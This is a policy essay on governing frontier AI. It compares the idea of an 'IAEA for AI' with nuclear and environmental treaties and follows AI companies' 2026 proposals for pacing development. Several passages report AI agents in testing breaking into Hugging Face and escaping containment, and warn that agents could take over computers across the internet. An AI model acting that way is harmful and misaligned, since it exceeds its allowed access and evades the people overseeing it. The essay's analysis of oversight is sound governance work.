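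The IAEA has the least access in countries that already have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, inspectors see only selected facilities and governments may withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular items.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off the IAEA's assistance and ask for the return of materials, which hurts only a country that depends on them. The Security Council decides on sanctions or force, and its five permanent members, who each have a veto, are the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

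### Iran: finding a breach and stopping it

Iran started a secret nuclear program around the end of the 1990s. After Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had violated the NPT. According to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, the IAEA's Board then reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed and led to negotiations. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its program and accepted extensive inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions. The deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, according to Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons.

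The IAEA had measured this uranium, and its last figure was 440.9 kg, as reported in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running.

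The bombing also ended most of the monitoring. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but 17 months later the IAEA still could not establish what had happened to it. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran came back into effect in 2025, as the U.S. government noted in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board, but they did not restore access. In the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's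 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

Watson wrote in 2023 that the IAEA model had "already failed". Belfield replies that, by most assessments, the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. The Iranian case mostly supports Belfield. Inspectors confirmed the violation and kept track of the stockpile until the war, and few people doubted their main findings. But governments could not agree on how to respond, or keep to a deal they had made. Brundage thinks the crisis might never have happened if the 2016 deal had survived, and concludes that an IAEA for AI would be useful but could not settle such conflicts.

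According to Wasil, the chemical weapons inspectorate suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, while Russia, Syria's ally, blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. An AI body that relied on the Council would be weaker still, because the United States and China could themselves veto measures against them.

### Three kinds of environmental institution

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 to assess climate science. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review the published literature, and government delegates then approve the main summary line by line. This approval is slow, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown. The IPCC cannot require any country to cut emissions. A full round of reports takes five to eight years, which is far too slow for frontier AI.

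The UN climate convention of 1992 created a forum for negotiating cuts. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted binding targets, but the United States never ratified it and Canada pulled out rather than pay for missing its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires less. Each country must set its own target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it does not have to meet its targets, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Almost every country joined on these terms, but the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Global emissions are higher than they were in 2015, although forecasts of future warming have come down, partly because clean energy has become cheaper.

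The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is much stricter. It set a binding timetable for phasing out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members may not trade in these chemicals with non-members. Developing countries got an extra ten years and, from 1991, a fund to help pay for the change. Every member of the UN has joined, production of the original chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

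The Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because compliance was cheap. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits while it was developing substitutes. For the United States, the expected benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the costs, even if no other country acted. The trade rules gave reluctant governments a reason to join, since a country outside the treaty would lose both suppliers and customers. Members could also vote to tighten the timetable as the science advanced, without negotiating a new treaty.

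Enforcement was easier for the same reason. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. China had little reason to protect factories making an outdated chemical, whereas Iran's leaders saw uranium enrichment as a matter of national security.

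Trager and colleagues borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade rules for their scheme to certify countries, which is plausible because there are few chipmakers and frontier developers. But AI has no equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator manufacturer could change the coolant and keep selling refrigerators, while a company that delays its next model has nothing equally good to sell instead. Trade penalties for AI would need to be heavier than those for CFCs to outweigh the much greater temptation to break the rules.

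### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The case for an IAEA for AI assumes that AI depends on a scarce physical input, that its development is visible, that governments agree on the danger, that inspectors can separate civilian from military uses, and that the great powers will support the body.

Advanced chips are the AI counterpart of enriched uranium. Critics in Hatz's review object that AI is software, that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a trained model's weights. Belfield replies that although a finished model may be intangible, making one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy. He adds that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, and that these chips go out of date too fast for a country to stockpile them for long. Belfield and Brundage both think computing supply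 chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones because chipmaking is concentrated.

They are right about training new frontier models, but their reply does not cover models that already exist, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did. A compute threshold for AI would also need regular revision as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has used 25 kg for highly enriched uranium since 1980.

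Training also resembles enrichment in its visibility. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, which would be very hard to hide. Brundage agrees that inspectors could track the ten largest data centers but expects the top 100 or 1,000 to be much harder. He worries most about what he calls the "last mile". In Iran, outsiders could verify large-scale enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspector might likewise find every data center and still miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research. Under the 2016 deal, the world would have had about a year's warning of an Iranian bomb. With AI, Brundage writes, a dangerous change might take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows.

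Agreement on the danger is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a comparable disaster. Belfield replies that the key states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new generation of models will supply the missing evidence. Brundage adds that hardly anyone wants AI systems to go rogue or to make biological weapons easier to build, so governments could at least agree on minimum standards. He concedes, however, that such standards might cover only the most extreme risks.

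History suggests that agreement about a danger and its cause matters less than critics suppose. The Baruch Plan failed even though the danger of nuclear weapons was widely recognized in 1946. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. What each country stood to lose by complying seems to have mattered more.

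The analogy is weakest when it comes to separating civilian from military uses. The Bushehr reactor runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, which would need much more enrichment for use in a bomb, and inspectors can measure the difference in a sample. The distinction is imperfect, as Iran's 60% uranium shows, but it lets the IAEA offer countries nuclear power without offering them weapons. A general-purpose AI model that can find and repair security holes in software can also find holes to attack. Belfield avoids this problem by proposing an agency that would promote frontier AI while ensuring that nobody developed or deployed it in an unsafe or insecure way, for civilian or military purposes. This is a sensible change, but "unsafe" has no agreed measurement comparable to a percentage of uranium-235.

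That leaves support from the great powers. Boudreaux and colleagues think a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and what they would gain from restraint. They also warn, with the Baruch Plan in mind, that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Belfield proposes starting without China, using the allies' control of chips. He admits that critics could call his agreement unfair to the countries it excludes, as they do the NPT. But export controls already deny China advanced chips, and his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access by accepting verification.

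The NPT gives this some support, since France and China did not join until 1992 and the treaty worked tolerably well without them. But both already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty would have let them keep their arsenals. Belfield's agreement would require China to accept foreign verification in a field where it is behind and trying to catch up, which is closer to what Baruch asked of the Soviet Union.

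The IAEA also developed slowly. It was about 13 years old when its members settled on a model agreement for full inspections, and the Additional Protocol came only after another quarter of a century and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Belfield finds this slow growth encouraging because it suggests an AI agency could start small, but recursive self-improvement may not give it decades to grow.

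### Borrowing the tools without the institution

Even if an AI body should not copy the IAEA as a whole, some of the IAEA's methods may be useful. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. For each counterpart, she considered how technically complex it would be, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. She discussed three in detail.

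The most feasible IAEA practice to copy for AI is a database of public information. The IAEA's software searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities, and adds new items twice a day. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. A version for AI could collect model releases, patents, research papers and shipping data on chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or government.

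Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as details of their uranium trade, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of annually. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add incident reports, detailed results from attempts to make the model misbehave, and notices of outside audits. Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might persuade companies to do this, but they would still choose what to disclose.

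She gives a low rating to the AI counterpart of the nuclear inventory, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, down to the memory and cooling systems. Companies would probably submit such lists only to a central authority with the power to demand them, and no such authority exists.

Unfortunately, the other tools depend on the inventory. In Krawec's account, the IAEA works because it checks states' declarations against inspectors' measurements and public sources. It uses its database mainly to test those declarations. Researchers who built a similar database for AI could spot an unannounced data center, but they would have no official list to compare it with and no right to enter it.

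## What AI companies and their leaders have asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA", an authority that could demand such records and send people to check them. The heads of other frontier companies have since made their own proposals, most of them in 2026. Nearly all want governments to coordinate, but they differ on who should lead and seldom say who could order a company to slow down.

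### OpenAI from 2023 to June 2026

OpenAI's first proposal was its strongest, because it would have let the authority restrict projects as well as inspect them. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also suggested that developers might agree, with the authority's backing, to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year. They gave no figure for this limit or for the threshold at which the authority could step in, and did not say which countries would belong.

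Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the comparison on 19 February 2026 in New Delhi, at the fourth of the annual AI summits that began at Bletchley. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), he said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and that such a body should be able to respond quickly as circumstances change. "May need" is weaker than the 2023 wording, and his reported remarks include nothing about inspections. He seemed at least as worried about concentrated power, and said that centralizing AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

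In May OpenAI backed a body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report, listed the body's main tasks as developing safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. These tasks involve assessing evidence and setting standards. They don't include inspections or the power to restrict anyone. Including China was the bolder part of the proposal, but it was unclear why China would accept American leadership.

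In early June, OpenAI published two documents within a week that described international oversight differently. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models and prioritize monitoring progress toward recursive self-improvement. It also wanted the US government to play a leading role in setting international standards. The agenda mentioned "international governance bodies" only as one of several more ambitious ideas that policymakers should begin considering.

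On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) were much more definite in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep pace. They thought this was important because companies and countries find it hard to escape competitive incentives.

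This is OpenAI's clearest statement of 2026 that an international body should be able to slow AI development. It is in tension with the first of the company's three goals in the same document, which is to build an automated AI researcher. Such a system is among the technologies most likely to make a slowdown necessary. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, is so hard that researchers will need AI's help with it. That is a serious argument, but it means that OpenAI would speed up now and the ability to slow down would come "ultimately". They did not say who would decide when to slow down.

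### Amodei's coalition and Hassabis's condition

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began with national regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that governments should regulate frontier models as they regulate airplanes. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He acknowledged that governments might need harsher rules if AI systems became more like the raw material for nuclear weapons than like airplanes.

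Internationally, Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and align their safety rules. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition itself could not inspect or restrict a company.

Like Belfield's plan, Amodei's uses access to chips as an incentive, but it would require China and other members to reject AI-powered repression in addition to accepting verification. Amodei has good reasons to care about repression, since he expects AI to make dictatorships much harder to remove. But the condition has little to do with losing control of AI systems, and it makes China, the second-largest developer of frontier AI, less likely ever to join.

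Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a larger set of institutions in 2025: a joint research center modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; an agency like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects; and a kind of technical United Nations above them. At Davos in January 2026, he said that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Under that condition, Google would not have to act until almost everyone else had agreed. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, later cited him in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* as one of several prominent leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down.

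### What the employees asked for

In the July 2026 statement, employees of frontier AI companies asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development at the frontier. They say that such tools do not exist today, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories want the option to slow down later if they turn out to need more time. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they propose neither a treaty nor an oversight body. Someone could sign as a precaution whether they expect AI research to stay manageable or to end in disaster. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of a "deadly race" and said that humanity must coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped more modestly that companies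 would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

This breadth helps explain who signed. Signatories included Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The number of signatories grew from 1,171 to more than 1,300 by the following month, according to oliviahelens's *Biosecurity state capacity*. Most signed as individuals, but Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*.

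In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman had been a leading proponent of faster AI development, but he now said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

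By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had gone further, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

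### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed plan yet from the head of a frontier company. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He lists three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

As a first step, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. Amodei considers these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

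The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He presumably has competition law in mind, since rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible." He stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance. He would begin with agreements that serve everyone's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company, calls to ‘pace’*.

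As Amodei summarizes them, none of these steps requires a new international organization. Evaluators would do the checking, and companies and governments would agree on the limits. This avoids spending years building an agency, but it leaves nobody outside the main parties to settle disputes. Landemore and Tang hope a citizens' assembly could fill that gap.

Amodei changed his mind because of both recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face breach. The breach did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with more capability but no worse aims could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had also had less severe incidents, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the breach had been its own.

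He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to work on alignment. He adds that developers could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That would require everyone to slow down by about the same amount, and Chinese leaders are unlikely to find a plan that preserves the US lead attractive.

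### Who supported the plan

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, replied on X, "Dario is right." He repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). In his reply, Musk endorsed the diagnosis, and perhaps the slowdown, but did not commit SpaceXAI to anything.

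Gibson also reported that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing its development of AI tools, which falls short of agreeing to join a slowdown. OpenAI did eventually follow Amodei on the first step by also promising to admit embedded evaluators.

Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) lists Amodei, Altman and Musk as the three chief executives who called for a global slowdown that day. Hassabis was not among them, though his earlier remarks are compatible with the plan. Soon after, on 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, something close to the plan's second step. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the companies were exploring a self-regulatory organization modeled on the one that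 oversees American brokers and investment firms. Such a body could start quickly because it needs no treaty, but it could not bind a Chinese developer, and its members would write their own rules.

### Altman at the Security Council

OpenAI published its own proposal for international standards, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. Its two main elements are a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, and common methods for measuring AI systems and reporting incidents. Another heading in the proposal is "The United States should lead". Ruberry (2026) accordingly described it as a call for an American-led coalition in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*.

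Two days later Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the UN Security Council. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman asked for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted companies and governments to report incidents quickly, through secure channels connecting officials with technical experts and infrastructure operators.

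In the most demanding part of his speech, Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people estimate it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than any threshold in Amodei's plan. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil would, and could stop a training run before it began.

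But the effect of such a rule depends on who judges the case. If OpenAI judges its own, the rule adds little to what the company already says it does. An outside body would need access to the plans for the run and the power to refuse permission, which is the kind of authority OpenAI proposed in 2023. The standards Altman requested could give such a body its criteria but would not create it. He did say that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

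The reception suggested that the Council would not give him an inspectorate anyway. The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). By the end of November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders had moved on to more specific ideas. His was a speed limit on AI development, and theirs was to limit capability.

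| Proposal | Who would lead | Who would belong | Could it slow development? | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for superintelligence, May 2023 | An international authority | Unspecified | Yes, above a threshold | The threshold, and what to do about states that refuse |
| New Delhi speech, February 2026 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Nearly everything |
| US-led body, May 2026 | United States | Leading governments, including China | Not among its reported tasks | Why China would accept American leadership |
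| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Unspecified | The leading AI efforts | Yes, "when needed" | Who decides when, and who enforces it |
| Coalition of democracies, June 2026 | Democracies | Democracies, then states that meet their standards | Only through each member's power to block releases | How to restrain developers outside it |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | An international effort with US support | Unspecified | It would develop the tools to do so | Which tools, and who would use them |
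| Three steps, September 2026 | United States and other democracies | Their companies, then authoritarian states | Yes, by agreement | How to verify what authoritarian states do |
| OpenAI's standards, September 2026 | United States | A coalition of countries | Only if someone enforced Altman's rule on training | Who would judge a developer's evidence |

OpenAI has gone back and forth between supporting a body that could stop a company and one that would mainly write tests. As reported, the version with China as a member had the least power. Such limited power may be realistic, because governments that distrust each other are more likely to share benchmarks than to submit to a common inspector. It could also mean that OpenAI has never decided how much authority it wants anyone to have over it.

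### How self-serving are the calls?

Dave Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, thinks that Amodei believes what he writes but that his plan should not be trusted. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which the company can revise whenever they get in its way. Under the plan, governments would require every developer to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the costs would fall mostly on its competitors. Karpf adds that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock listing.

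Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, Karpf expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed. He also expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them, since the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.

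Other parts of the record fit the charge of self-interest. Amodei presents pacing as a way to keep commercial advantage and the American lead. The export controls he favors hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI wants a federal law on frontier safety that would override state laws on the same risks, which would spare it from answering to many regulators. Both companies want their own government to lead. Their promise to slow down once everyone else does commits a company to nothing until everyone else agrees.

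Karpf goes too far, however, when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, which would supply much of the force that Karpf finds missing. In June he had asked for a government power to block releases. A leading AI company has a lot to lose from such a power, which would apply to Anthropic's models first if they were the most capable. A firm that cared only about profit might still accept this to burden smaller competitors, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

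The support from Altman and Musk suggests that the plan would not help only Anthropic, but they may have self-interested reasons to praise it. Karpf describes Anthropic as winning the race, and companies that are behind gain if the leader slows down. The employees' support is stronger evidence, because people who work for AI companies, and often own shares in them, generally stand to lose money from a slowdown. But they signed a request for tools, which is much easier to support than a delay to their own next model.

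Voluntary slowdowns are a better test of the companies' commitment than their public requests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, Gibson reported. Altman evidently had such episodes in mind when he told the Security Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past." But a company whose own agents have just escaped has ordinary reasons to stop and fix the problem. The Astra delay also cannot have lasted long, since Axios describes the model as already released by 9 September.

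Anthropic has let in evaluators who have the right to publish their findings, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks matters to a company that believes its Chinese competitors are close behind, but it is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei says researchers could use well. Anthropic can also end the delay at any time.

Some of the sharpest doubts come from people who have worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay appeared. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted by Nolan, and he accused both of racing straight toward self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who remains at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Their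 statements make it hard to dismiss the companies' warnings as marketing, because companies don't usually want their staff to accuse them of gambling with people's lives. They also suggest that sincere fear has done little to change how the companies behave.

Most plausibly, the leaders mean what they say about the danger and have designed their proposals so that restraint would burden their own companies as little as possible. These motives are compatible, and a good agreement could use both. Governments would be unwise to let the companies write the terms, but they can accept the offer without waiting for the leaders' motives to become purer.

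Grace (April 2026) observed in *An easy coordination problem?* that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, and asked what, in practical terms, stops them from coordinating. Amodei's answer is that companies legally need government support for some agreements, and that an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Neither obstacle prevented the companies from jointly asking for a specific numerical limit on themselves, enforced by a regulator. By the time of the Security Council meeting, five months after Grace wrote, they had jointly begun work on a standards body.

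## What pacing would mean and how it could be measured

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for slowing AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted companies to wait a set number of days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI wanted to limit how capable models may become and raise the limit as safety methods improved. Both count as pacing, and so do several older and stricter ideas.

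### Five kinds of rule

A pause halts a defined kind of development for a fixed time or until a condition is met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No major laboratory stopped. The letter gave no way to tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

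A prohibition has no end date. In October 2025 the same institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Such a ban would affect companies little today, since superintelligence does not exist and they could go on selling ordinary AI products. Later, someone would have to make the difficult decision of which training run might produce it.

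A compute cap limits either the operations in one training run, as in the MIRI agreement, or all the compute a company uses for AI research. Caps on single runs have looked weaker since 4 December, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his comments in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Belfield's scheme would have given those models no extra scrutiny. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

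The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements based on compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute. Either way, outsiders had overestimated the compute behind many frontier models, and a treaty based on their estimates would have set its cap too high.

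Under a capability threshold, a company may take its models past a measured level of ability only after proving that its safeguards are good enough. This is the most direct way to tie progress to safety, but it requires reliable tests of both the models' abilities and the safeguards.

Under a waiting period, a company may train a new model but must wait a set number of days before using it to help build its successor. The rule targets recursive self-improvement and needs less measurement than the other rules, though someone must still decide which models are new enough for it to apply.

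### Amodei's principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause in June. Scientific American reported that the company had suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

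Amodei proposes a US law based on five principles instead:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would act as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
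5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The largest change from his June proposal is that the government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as releases. This closes an important gap, because a model can speed up its developer's research long before it is released.

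Unlike the federal law that OpenAI wants, this one would set minimum requirements, so states could pass stricter laws. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that followed every rule would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The fifth principle is the most ambitious and the hardest to apply. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government the power to block models. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. His group prefers to cap the compute companies spend on AI research. Such a cap would spare officials from judging whether a model is safe. It would also slow the search for better algorithms,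 because it covers experiments as well as the final training run.

### How much a waiting period slows a company

Amodei would draw a line somewhere between everyday uses of AI in research and full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

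Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days, and each model helps build the next. If all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, to 134 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75%, to 210 days.

Those figures are upper limits, because the staff would keep working with the previous model. If research with the old model goes 80% as fast as with the new one, a 90-day wait still produces 72 days' worth of progress. The company loses only 18 days, and the cycle takes 138 days, which is 15% longer. With a 14-day wait, it would lose less than three days, or about 2%. In general, the time lost is the length of the wait multiplied by the share of research speed given up by using the older model.

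The rule therefore has the most effect when each model is much better at research than the one before. If the old model were only half as fast as the new one, the 90-day wait would set research back 45 days rather than 18. A fixed wait also has more effect if AI shortens the cycle, since 90 days is three-quarters of a 120-day cycle but three times a 30-day one. Both effects are useful in a rule meant to limit runaway progress.

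A company could weaken the rule by making many small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland assumes companies could not do this. In his group's simulations, the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. The table shows the median delay to two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

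| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Still, the pattern makes sense. The delay to the first milestone is about as long as a single wait, however many models the company builds along the way, as one would expect if older models do most of the work during each wait. The delay roughly doubles by the second milestone, presumably because AI systems are by then doing all the research and the company loses more by using an old one.

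### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei explained that the company had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security, and needed time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's post. In a comment on that post, Roger Dearnaley noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

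Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group simulated the delay in its model of AI progress, and he estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. He thinks the true postponement is slightly longer.

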